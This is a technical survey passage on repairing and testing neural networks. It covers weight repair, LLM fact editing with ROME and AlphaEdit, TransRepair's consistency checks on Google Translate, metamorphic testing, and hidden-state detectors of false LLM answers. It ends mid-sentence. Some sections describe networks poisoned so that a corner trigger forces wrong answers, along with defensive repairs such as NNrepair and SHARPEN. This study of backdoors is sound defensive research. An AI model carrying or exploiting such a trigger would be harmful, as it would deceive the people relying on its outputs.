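The second test repaired a digit classifier along 100 lines, each running from a clear picture to a foggy version of it. The original network correctly classified 96.5% of clear digits and 19.5% of foggy ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 10,000 foggy and 10,000 clear test pictures.

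| Method | Gain on foggy digits | Loss on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | 42.9 | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| Provable repair, layer 3 | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |

Sotoudeh and Thakur stress that fine-tuning is unreliable, and the third row supports this. But fine-tuning in the fourth row does better than provable repair of layer 3 in every column, and its gain on foggy digits is larger than their phrase "slightly better" suggests. Fine-tuning gives no guarantee, so a developer who needs every point on certain lines to be right has a reason to use the linear program. One who wants good average accuracy could try fine-tuning with several learning rates.

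Their third network, which has 13,350 weights and advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, violated a known safety rule in some situations. The repair covered ten flat slices of the five-dimensional space of situations and took 21 seconds. It broke none of 5,466 test cases that the network had handled correctly, whereas fine-tuning broke 650. It also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices. The repaired network still violates the rule in the other 290, so the proof holds only for the slices and the network as a whole remains unsafe.

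### Repair by constraint solving without a full guarantee

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath et al., 2021) also solves for weight changes, but first narrows down which weights to change. Nobody knows what the hidden units in a middle layer should output, so the tool finds patterns of active and inactive units that usually accompany a correct answer and uses them as an oracle.

In a small example from NNrepair, correctly classified inputs of class 0 leave one unit off and turn another on, but a misclassified input turns both on. NNrepair compares how strongly each incoming connection acts on misclassified and correctly classified inputs, picks the connection with the highest score, and uses a solver to find a new weight for it. Changing that weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the unit off for the misclassified input without affecting the correctly classified ones.

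NNrepair repairs one class at a time and then combines the results. To repair the last layer, it used five failing inputs, at least five passing inputs and five adjustable weights for each class. With larger numbers, the solver often found no solution. Each partial repair satisfies its own examples, but the combined network lacks the kind of guarantee that provable repair gives.

The table shows the best results for four networks. A poisoned network was trained on data that an attacker altered so that a white square in the corner of a picture triggers a wrong answer. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

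| Network | Change on faulty inputs | Change on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, poisoned | +45.56 points | −3.11 points |
| Digits, adversarial inputs | +10.40 points | −3.14 points |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | +3.77 points | −0.61 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial inputs | +0.34 points | −0.07 points |

The repaired network in the first row still misreads 44% of the poisoned digits, and it makes about 311 more errors than before the repair on a standard test set of 10,000 normal digits. Usman and colleagues found that including more normal examples in the constraints reduced these extra errors but also weakened the repair. They used the test data to choose the best way of combining the partial repairs, so a developer who has to choose in advance may get worse results.

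One way to limit the damage is to leave the original network in place for most inputs. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang et al., 2020) splits the input space into regions, uses a verifier to find those where the network may violate a required property, and adds a gate that sends inputs from those regions to a modified copy. The modification sets the outputs of a few units to constants rather than changing the weights. The method succeeded in about 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of network, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals 97.5% of the time. It requires a precise description of each faulty region, which is available when the inputs are an aircraft's distance and speed but not when the region is defined by the topic of a prompt.

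### What carries over to LLMs

None of these experiments involved an LLM. RNNRepair needs the training data and another round of training, both of which are easy to provide for a digit network. For an LLM, the index would have to cover trillions of tokens. Indexing the much smaller sets of examples that developers use for fine-tuning might be practical, but the method would still face the problem that an LLM's current state isn't its whole memory.

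The linear program also grows quickly. A single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in Llama-7b has about 16.8 million weights, 23 times as many as all of SqueezeNet. Requiring "Canberra" to be the most likely next token adds 31,999 inequalities for each prompt, one for each of the other tokens in the 32,000-token vocabulary. Region repair is also a poor fit for text, since a guarantee about the points between two prompts would mostly cover inputs that nobody can type, because text changes by whole words or characters.

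LLM researchers have instead developed locate-and-edit methods, which find the layers where a fact seems to be stored and change them directly. The best-known early method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. They tested it on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion).

To find the place, ROME garbles the subject of a sentence, such as "Australia", and then restores the original activations one at a time to see which of them bring back the LLM's original answer. The edit treats one matrix W in that area as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, and the matrix turns it into an output Wk that carries what the LLM associates with it. ROME searches for an output v that would make the LLM write "Canberra", and then sets

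W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the vectors that the matrix receives on a large sample of ordinary text. If C were the identity matrix, the formula would be the one that gave (0.6, 0.3) for the two-feature network. With the real C, ROME makes the change that least disturbs the matrix's outputs on the sample, which suits repair better than making the smallest change in the weights.

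Single edits of this kind usually work, but their damage accumulates. In 2024, Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli made long series of edits with ROME and a successor called MEMIT. The LLMs gradually lost earlier edits and other knowledge, then abruptly lost most of their abilities.

AlphaEdit, from Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, tries to prevent this by restricting each edit to directions that hardly affect the sampled vectors. In the two-feature network, a change that raises the score of (2, 1) by 1.5 and leaves the score of the protected input, (3, 1.1), unchanged must be (−2.06, 5.63). This change is about nine times as long as (0.6, 0.3) and could disturb a third input badly. With only two weights, protecting a second input that points in another direction would rule out any repair. A matrix in an LLM has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room for repairs,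 but the method protects only the sampled knowledge. Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on models up to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and found that it withstood long series of edits much better than ROME.

These methods suit errors that consist of one wrong fact, but toxic or biased text has no single subject to look up. IRepair, which Sayem Imtiaz and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles such text by repeatedly selecting the layers that contribute most to it and training only those. The experiments used fairly small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families.

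*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent tool, SHARPEN, which ranks a network's units by their Shapley values to choose where to make repairs. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. SHARPEN estimates how much each unit contributes to an answer, picking out first the suspicious layers and then the suspicious units within them. It then tries random changes to those units' weights, keeps the better ones, and uses them to guide the next round of changes.

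On a poisoned image classifier, SHARPEN's search on units chosen by its ranking cut the attack's success rate by 99.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6%. The same search on randomly chosen units cut the success rate by only 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the ranking. However, SHARPEN ranked the units by comparing the poisoned network with a clean version from before the attack, and a developer who still has the clean version could just use it. Accuracy also fell more in some other cases, including by 11.3% on a larger classifier.

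SHARPEN was applied to image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. Sun and colleagues name LLMs as future work and give the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as the main obstacle. ROME, AlphaEdit and IRepair do work on LLMs, but they search layers and activations for the fault instead of using a state machine, so RNNRepair remains the main example of using an abstract model to guide repairs to the weights.

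## Testing and repairing machine translations without access to the model

Users of a service such as Google Translate can't repair the network's weights because they can see only the input and output text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, showed that this text can be enough to find and correct some inconsistent translations. Their tool, TransRepair, makes small changes to a sentence, compares the translations, and uses the ones that agree to correct the one that doesn't. It does not build an abstract model.

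In July 2019, Google Translate turned "Male students do good research in computer science" into a Chinese sentence meaning that they do very good research. With "Female" in place of "Male", the translation meant that they do a lot of research. A program can detect this inconsistency without knowing Chinese, because replacing "male" with "female" should change only the matching part of the translation.

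### Making the test sentences

TransRepair replaces one word at a time with a similar one. To find similar words it uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in. For two words with vectors v and w,

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

TransRepair accepts a pair of words if their similarity exceeds 0.9 in two separately trained sets of word vectors, which gave 131,933 pairs. Opposites such as "male" and "female" can score highly because they occur in similar contexts. This is not a problem, since replacing one word with the other doesn't have to preserve the sentence's meaning.

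Some replacements break the grammar. "One" and "another" are similar by this measure, but "a good another" is ungrammatical. TransRepair therefore replaces only nouns, adjectives and numbers, and uses a parser to check that the new word is the same part of speech as the old one. It produced 21,960 candidates from 2,001 news sentences, and the parser check removed 79% of them.

Sun and colleagues examined 400 of the remaining 4,692 sentences by hand and found 397 usable, a precision of 99%. One of the three failures turned "a kind spirit" into "a sort spirit". Another turned "Two earthquakes with magnitude 4.4 and 4.5 respectively" into six earthquakes.

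### Comparing two translations

The metamorphic relation is that the two translations should match apart from the replaced word. TransRepair can't determine for certain which Chinese characters belong to that word, so it finds every stretch where the translations differ and deletes these stretches one at a time. The consistency score is the highest similarity between any two of the resulting texts.

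Sun and colleagues tried four measures of similarity. One of them uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

similarity = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer text

Here are the two translations, with one syllable for each Chinese character:

- Male students: **nan** xue sheng zai ji suan ji ke xue fang mian zuo le hen **hao de** yan jiu
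- Female students: **nü** xue sheng zai ji suan ji ke xue fang mian zuo le hen **duo** yan jiu

They have 18 and 17 characters, of which 15 match. "Hen hao de" means "very good" and "hen duo" means "a lot".

| Deleted from the first | Deleted from the second | Length of the longer text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 18 | 15/18 = 0.833 |
| nan | nü | 17 | 15/17 = 0.882 |
| hao de | duo | 16 | 15/16 = 0.938 |

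The other combinations score no higher, so the consistency score is 0.938. That score comes from deleting the words that reveal the error rather than the words for "male" and "female". Taking the highest score makes the test lenient, which reduces false alarms. But 0.938 is below the threshold of 0.963, so TransRepair reports an inconsistency. If only "nan" and "nü" had differed, deleting them would have left identical texts and a score of 1.

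The score also depends on sentence length. With 14 more matching characters, the same error would score 29/30, or 0.967, and pass.

Sun and colleagues labelled 100 translations by hand and chose the threshold that agreed best with their labels. With this measure, TransRepair flags 44% of Google's translations at a threshold of 1, 18% at 0.9 and 7% at 0.8.

### Repair by agreement

To repair a translation, TransRepair translates 16 variants of the sentence and looks for a better translation among them.

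1. Rank all the translations, including that of the original sentence.
2. If the original's translation comes first, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, take the top variant and use a word-alignment program, which matches words with their translations, to locate the replaced word in the Chinese text.
4. Put the Chinese for the original word in its place.
5. Check that a number has replaced only a number and that, for other words, the grammatical structure is intact. If not, try the next translation in the ranking.

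TransRepair can rank the translations in two ways. The black-box version uses only the outputs and ranks each translation by its average similarity to the others. The grey-box version ranks them by the probability that the translator gave each one. Google Translate doesn't provide these probabilities, so only the black-box version works there.

Suppose TransRepair has four translations, three with "hen hao de" and one, for female students, with "hen duo". For simplicity, let two translations with the same phrase have a similarity of 1 and two with different phrases 0.94. The average similarity to the other translations is then 0.94 for the "hen duo" translation and (1 + 1 + 0.94)/3 = 0.98 for each of the others. TransRepair takes one of these others, such as the translation for male students, and replaces "nan" with "nü". The result means that female students do very good research, which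 is the repair Sun and colleagues report for this sentence.

If three of the four translations had said "hen duo", the same procedure would have replaced the one correct translation with the error. Agreement among variants works like a vote, so it helps only when most of the translations are right. The grey-box version uses the translator's probabilities instead, but a translator can also give a high probability to a wrong translation.

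TransRepair can't damage the translations of unrelated sentences, as repairing a model's weights can. But it leaves the fault in the model, so it has to check every new sentence. Checking takes about one second, and a repair takes about three more. Retraining the researchers' own translator took 19 hours, and more training data might not have helped, since inconsistencies didn't clearly drop when the researchers went from using 70% of the data to using all of it.

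### How good the repairs were

Sun and colleagues tested Google Translate and a translator that they trained on about 23 million sentence pairs. Their own translator used the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. The ranges in the table cover the four similarity measures.

| | Google Translate | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs, judged by hand | 36% | 47% |
| Inconsistent pairs, judged by TransRepair | 36–41% | 40–46% |
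| Share repaired, black-box | 25–29% | 19–20% |
| Share repaired, grey-box | not available | 30% |

The paper's abstract gives 40% for the transformer, which is the lowest of these figures and well below the 47% found by hand.

The 99% precision applies only to the English test sentences. When TransRepair compared the translations, 19% to 23% of its reports about Google Translate were false alarms, as were 9% to 12% of those about the transformer. Some arose because Chinese has several ways of saying the same thing, such as two phrases for "not yet" that share no characters.

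A pair counts as repaired once it passes the consistency test, even if the translations are no better. Two of the researchers therefore compared translations before and after repair in a sample of 298 pairs for each translator. In total, across both translators and both versions of the repair, TransRepair changed 124 pairs, and 108 of them (87%) became more consistent. Of the 248 individual translations in these pairs, 67 (27%) became better and 20 (8%) became worse. The other 161 were about as good as before, so most of the repairs improved consistency but not quality.

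Users mainly care about the translation of the sentence they typed, not its variants. For Google Translate, the black-box repair improved the translations of 10 of the 39 original sentences in the changed pairs and made 6 worse, a small net gain for 16 extra translations per sentence. Using four variants would require only a quarter as many extra translations. In the grey-box tests on the transformer, four variants fixed 490 inconsistencies and 16 fixed 583.

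Later work has refined the tests. *Improving Machine Translation Systems via Isotopic Replacement* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the whole sentence. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) links each fragment of one translation to its counterpart in the other before comparing them. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, by an average of 29.9% over earlier methods.

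### Test sentences that change the right answer

Many tools for testing text classifiers also replace words, but they rely on the correct answer staying the same, which is a harder condition to meet than TransRepair's. One tool changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review and still treated negative as the correct label.

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often generated tests produce false alarms. They generated 8,000 tests with four tools, and 3,262 of these seemed to reveal errors. Crowd workers judged a sample of 500 apparent errors and found that 44% were false alarms, because the change to the sentence had altered the correct answer. They also found 57% of the sentences unnatural.

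AEON, the tool that Huang and colleagues built in response, gives each generated sentence two scores. The first estimates whether the meaning has stayed the same. It compares both the whole sentences and each changed word with the two words on either side, so that a small but important change isn't averaged out. The context helps with words that have several meanings. For example, "indicted" can replace "charged" in a sentence about a court case but not in one about an iPhone battery.

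The second score estimates how natural the sentence is. AEON hides each word in turn and has BERT, a language model from 2018, estimate the probability of that word from the rest of the sentence. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, so one very unlikely word lowers it a lot.

The scores agree only moderately with human judgement, with an average ROC AUC of about 0.74 for meaning and 0.63 for naturalness. Keeping only sentences that scored well on both measures still reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues apparently set the cut-offs on the same 500 cases, so the improvement could be smaller on new tests.

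For TransRepair, only the naturalness score would be useful, because the meaning score would penalise changes that TransRepair needs, such as "male" to "female". The naturalness score might catch "a sort spirit", but probably not the six earthquakes.

### Metamorphic tests of LLMs

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, LLMs from 2023 and 2024. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether one statement follows from another. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a statement neither followed from a description nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow.

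The LLMs violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 38% of them to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper about the same tool, reports that this rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which hardly anyone would recognise. In other cases, the comparison program failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown".

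Randomness adds to the problem. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, 28% failed every time and 38% failed in at most half of the runs. They conclude that the randomness isn't a major concern, but a developer who runs each test once will still get many reports that are hard to reproduce.

The main weakness of metamorphic testing is still that answers can be consistent but wrong. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their questions came with correct answers.

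| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests. The relation still held in most of these cases (about 27% of all tests), so metamorphic testing missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. The true figure may differ somewhat, because questions in one of the tasks could have several good answers, and Cho and colleagues kept only one, picked at random, as correct. However, the 11% includes real errors that appeared only after the input changed, which checking the original answer alone would have missed.

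This is a problem for tools that use consistency to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements). *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaQA, which assumes that a hallucinated answer will violate the relations. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods miss any falsehood that the LLM repeats in every variant. It also describes DrHall, which varies the questions more, for example by asking in several languages and taking a vote. This helps if the LLM makes different mistakes in different languages.

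*Drowzee* (2024) avoids the problem by generating questions with known answers. It collects facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives new ones by logical rules. For example, if Canberra is in Australia and Australia is in the southern hemisphere, then Canberra is in the southern hemisphere. In tests of six LLMs, hallucination rates ranged from 24.7% to 59.8%. However, Drowzee needs a database of facts, whereas the main attraction of metamorphic testing is that it works without one.

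TransRepair's repair method is even harder to transfer to LLMs. In a translation, changing one word of the input should change only a small part of the output, so a program can swap that part back. Changing "Australia" to "Austria" in a question about capitals changes the answer from Canberra to Vienna, and swapping the country name back in the new answer doesn't recover the original one. An LLM repair would have to use paraphrases instead, which brings back the difficulty of keeping the meaning the same. For longer answers, it would also need to group outputs that have the same meaning but different wording.

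A violation also does little to help developers find the cause. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads a developer to a particular piece of code, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes, but the cause of an LLM's error may lie anywhere in billions of weights. Developers without access to those weights can still filter the outputs, change the prompt or ask the LLM again.

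## Building a Markov model of an LLM from its hidden states

A tester who runs an LLM on their own computers can record its activations at every token and group them into states, much as DeepStellar did with recurrent networks. Song and colleagues' framework, LUNA, builds states this way and then attaches a truth value to each one.

### From activations to states

LUNA first runs the LLM on prompts whose answers someone can judge. It records the outputs of the decoder blocks, the stacked layers that process each token in turn. In Llama-7b, these outputs total 131,072 numbers per token. Vectors this long are too hard to group directly, so LUNA, like DeepCruiser, uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions along which they vary most.

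The number of directions kept depends on the grouping method. A grid can use only a few, because m intervals on each of k axes give mᵏ cells. Song and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 10 axes with 5, 10 or 15 intervals each. Their grids ranged from 125 cells to about 577 billion, and nearly all the cells in the largest must have been empty.

Clustering creates states only where there are data, so it can work with longer vectors. When clustering, LUNA keeps 512, 1,024 or 2,048 directions and forms 200, 400 or 600 clusters. It uses either k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, or a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution and assigns each vector to the cluster most likely to have produced it. With a grid, LUNA can also combine two or three consecutive steps into one state, so that the state reflects a little of what came before.

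LUNA calculates its Markov chain's transition probabilities the same way DeepStellar does. It can also build a hidden Markov model (HMM) with 100, 200 or 400 hidden states, which emit the abstract states as observable symbols. The Baum-Welch algorithm fits the HMM by repeatedly estimating which of these hidden states probably produced the recorded traces, then adjusting the model's probabilities to make those traces more likely.

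The last step, semantics binding, gives each state a value. For questions of fact, a judge rates each answer as true or false, and every token in the answer gets that rating. A state's value is the average rating over all visits to it. This is imprecise, because the harmless opening words "The capital of Australia is" get the same rating as the "Sydney" that follows them. With enough answers, though, openings that occur in both true and false answers should end up near the overall average, while states that occur mainly in false answers get low values.

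To judge a new answer, LUNA averages the values of the states along its trace. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, an LLM falsely answers that water vapor is denser than air. The average is 0.04, so LUNA flags the answer. The value is only 0.01 at the word "denser", where the sentence becomes false.

LUNA is also designed to detect unusual and adversarial inputs. For these, it averages the transition probabilities instead of using truth values, on the assumption that a path with many rare steps is unlike the text used to build the chain.

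### A chain built from three answers

Suppose an LLM has written three short answers, and LUNA has grouped the activations into four states.

| Answer | Trace | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C | true |
| 2 | A-B-D | false |
| 3 | A-C-C | true |

Three steps leave A, two of them to B and one to C, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Two steps leave B, one to C and one to D, so each has probability 1/2. The only step out of C leads back to C.

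A occurs in two true answers and one false one, so its value is 2/3. B occurs in one of each, so its value is 1/2. All three visits to C belong to true answers and the only visit to D belongs to a false one, which gives values of 1 and 0. The traces then score

A-B-C: (2/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 0.72

A-B-D: (2/3 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.39

A-C-C: (2/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.89

A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the false answer. This isn't evidence that the method works, because the values come from the same three answers.

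The transition probabilities don't separate true answers from false ones here. If every answer starts in A, the trace A-B-C has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the other two traces each have the same probability.

A chain like this could also guide tests and repairs. As a hypothetical example, a tester would look for prompts that lead the LLM into B, the only state from which it went on to D. In the chain, a third of all answers reach D, compared with half of those that enter B, so people who judged only the answers that enter B would find an error every two judgements on average instead of every three.

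The advantage would be larger if B were rare. If only 5% of answers entered B, and errors arose only there, random testing would need 40 judgements per error, while testing guided by the chain would still need two. The tester would save judging time but not computing time, because they would have to run the LLM to find out whether an answer enters B. The tester could start from prompts that already lead to B, such as the first two here, and vary their wording.

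To repair output, a program could watch for D, delete the text back to the point where the LLM was in B, and let it continue with a new random draw. According to the chain, each attempt has a 1/2 chance of reaching C, so the chance of success within two attempts is 3/4. Restarting from A raises the chance per attempt to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, but the LLM has to rewrite two tokens instead of one.

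These odds assume that B works the same way for every prompt. The 1/2 could instead be an average over one prompt that always leads to C and another that always leads to D. Restarting the answer to the second prompt from B would then never help.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example of such a dead end. After "Pluto is the smallest", it is very hard to finish the sentence correctly, and GPT-4 wrote that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. A restart would have to begin before "smallest".

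### Why an exact chain is out of reach

The three-answer chain also allows A-B-C-C, a path found in none of the answers. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a Markov chain can reproduce an LLM exactly, without adding such paths, if each state is the whole text so far.

Let T be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the context window, the largest number of tokens that the LLM can take into account. Each step adds a token to the text. Once the text has K tokens, the oldest one drops out to make room. The number of states is therefore

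T + T² + … + Tᴷ

A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each state has two possible successors. For example, "01" leads to "010" or "011", and "011" leads to "110" or "111". Only 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 entries in the table of transition probabilities can therefore be above zero. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network of this size on a sequence of 40 digits and read off the whole table by giving the network every possible input.

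For GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, they calculate that the table has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so it covers a negligible part of the table.

An exact chain would be little use for testing even if a computer could store it. Until the context window is full, the text only gets longer, so the LLM never returns to an earlier state. Answers to different prompts would also hardly ever share a state, so a tester could learn almost nothing about a new answer from the truth values of old ones. Grouping states solves this problem, but it also puts texts that are likely to continue differently into the same state.

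### Which measures of quality matter

Song and colleagues use 12 measures to assess an abstract model. Some describe only its states and transitions. Succinctness, for example, is the number of abstract states divided by the number of concrete states. A model with a single state would score very well on this measure but be useless. Coverage measures how many states in the test data are missing from the model, so a lower value is better, which is almost the opposite of its usual meaning in testing. Sensitivity is the share of concrete states that move to a different abstract state after a tiny change.

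Keeping more directions in the compression step usually improved coverage but made the Markov model more sensitive to small changes.

Another measure uses the stationary distribution, which is the share of time a chain spends in each state in the long run. LUNA averages the unpredictability of the next step over that distribution. It then rates chains highest when they are about halfway between very repetitive and completely random.

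A chain's long-run behavior may have little to do with a single answer, however. In the exact chain of Zekri and colleagues, the stationary distribution doesn't depend on the prompt and gives no weight to texts shorter than the window. Their toy network took about 300 steps to reach this distribution at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at 2. At 0.2, it still hadn't converged after a million steps. An abstract chain may converge much faster, but Song and colleagues found no consistent link between this measure and how well LUNA detects errors.

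Two other measures did correlate with good detection. One is semantic preciseness, or how closely the state values match the judgements of new answers. In the three-answer example, the scores differ from the correct values of 1, 0 and 1 by 0.28, 0.39 and 0.11, an average error of 0.26. Across ten combinations of task and LLM, the correlation between preciseness and ROC AUC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00.

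The second is based on perplexity, which is low when a model gives a sequence a high probability. For a trace of n steps through the chain, perplexity is the nth root of 1 divided by the trace's probability. Each of the three traces has two steps and a probability of 1/3, so each has a perplexity of √3, or about 1.73. LUNA compares the perplexity of normal and abnormal cases, which is the same in this example. In the experiments, the size of the difference correlated with the ROC AUC at 0.37 to 0.90 in nine of the ten combinations and at −0.08 in the other.

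Both measures require labelled test cases. A developer who has those labels can calculate the ROC AUC directly, so the correlations are less useful in practice than they look.

For truthfulness, Song and colleagues recommend using four measures, including these two, to help choose a setting. On all four coding tasks, this method picked the setting with the highest ROC AUC, but they had used these tasks, among others, to select the measures. For factual questions to Llama2-7b, it picked a setting with a ROC AUC of 0.65. They describe this as among the top five, although the lowest value in their list of the top five is 0.68.

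### How well LUNA detects errors

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct, LLMs from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion weights. They tried 180 combinations of compression, grouping and type of model, using more than 6,300 hours of processor time.

The first two tasks use altered inputs, which are sentences in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, in one task and adversarial sentences in the other. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that are often answered falsely, for example with a common misconception. The tasks in HumanEval and MBPP are to write short Python programs, and those in CodeSearchNet and TL-CodeSum are to summarize code.

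| Task | LLM | Settings included | Mean ROC AUC | Best ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
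| MBPP | CodeLlama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Song and colleagues calculated these means only for settings in which the transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases. For TruthfulQA with Alpaca, that was about 36 of the 180 settings. The average over all settings was probably lower.

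The last column further overstates the method's performance, because the best of dozens of results is partly luck. The 0.90 comes from HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the fewest of any task here. On MBPP, a similar task with 399 problems, the same LLM reached 0.73.

The rows also measure different things. Only the last six test whether LUNA can detect faulty outputs, while the first four test whether it can detect altered inputs, even if the LLM then makes no mistake. Other LLMs produced the labels for four of those six, with a specially trained version of GPT-3 judging the TruthfulQA answers and GPT-3.5 judging the code summaries. LUNA's accuracy on those four therefore partly reflects how well it predicts the judge's decisions. The labels for HumanEval and MBPP are more reliable because they come from running each program on test cases.

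In the paper's main results, the best value for adversarial inputs with Llama2 is 0.80, but a later table gives 0.85 for one of the same settings. Another table lists a rank correlation of −1.23, which is impossible because rank correlations can't go below −1.

The best ROC AUC for TruthfulQA, 0.71, might be good enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but a program that rewrote every suspicious answer would rewrite many correct ones.

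In every task, the five best results came from Markov chains rather than HMMs. Compressing the hidden layer from its full width (4,096 numbers for Llama2) to 10 directions made no clear difference to the ROC AUC. Detection improved with the number of clusters up to about 1,000, then got worse. With very fine grids, the ROC AUC fell to 0.5, as it did for DeepStellar, probably for much the same reason.

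### A simpler classifier

LUNA's results would be easier to judge if compared with those of a method without a state machine. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA is an obvious candidate. It feeds the 4,096 activations of one layer, recorded as an LLM reads or writes a statement, into a small neural network with three hidden layers that estimates whether the statement is true.

To train the classifier, they collected 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and they replaced the number with another element's to get the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about the test topic.

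Half of the statements were false, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. With OPT-6.7b, an LLM from 2022, the best layer was the 20th of 32, with an average accuracy of 71%. The last layer reached only 64%, perhaps because it mostly serves to choose the next token. With Llama2-7b, the average was 83%. When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, it did little better than guessing.

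They also suggest a simple form of output repair that doesn't require transitions between states. The LLM deletes a statement that the classifier marks as false and writes a new one.

Song and colleagues didn't run SAPLMA on their tasks. They argue that a direct comparison is difficult because LUNA covers more kinds of error, and that LUNA can check an answer word by word while SAPLMA can only check it at the end. But they could have compared the two on TruthfulQA. A developer could also apply a classifier like SAPLMA after every token, although it would need training on unfinished statements.

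### Do the transitions add anything?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did make the comparison in *PoLLMgraph*. Two of them had also worked on LUNA. Their method groups activations in much the same way, into 250 abstract states by default, but uses the states differently.

The Markov chain version builds one chain from true answers and another from false ones, and then works out which chain better explains a new answer. In the three-answer example, two-thirds of the answers are true, and half of those go from A to B. The only false answer also goes from A to B. For a new answer that has got as far as A-B, the two explanations therefore have weights of

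true: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

false: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

so the odds are even. If the answer continues to D, only the false chain can explain it.

The other version fits an HMM with 100 hidden states to all the answers together. It finds the most likely hidden states for each labelled answer and counts how often each state occurs in true and false answers. The table gives the ROC AUC for LLMs with 13 billion weights. HaluEval is another collection of questions with true and false answers.

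| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Trained on HaluEval, tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.62 |
| PoLLMgraph, Markov chain | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.64–0.72 |
| PoLLMgraph, HMM | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.74–0.77 |

The HMM is clearly ahead in every column. Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of both versions to transitions, which SAPLMA ignores. With Llama-13B on TruthfulQA, the Markov chain on a grid scored 0.64 and SAPLMA 0.67, which contradicts their claim that both versions always beat the other methods based on activations.

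The formula for the HMM's predictions makes their explanation doubtful. To simplify the calculation, Zhu and colleagues assume that each hidden state depends only on whether the answer is true, and not on the previous hidden state. If y stands for "true" or "false", oₜ for the abstract state at token t and s for a hidden state, the weight of y becomes

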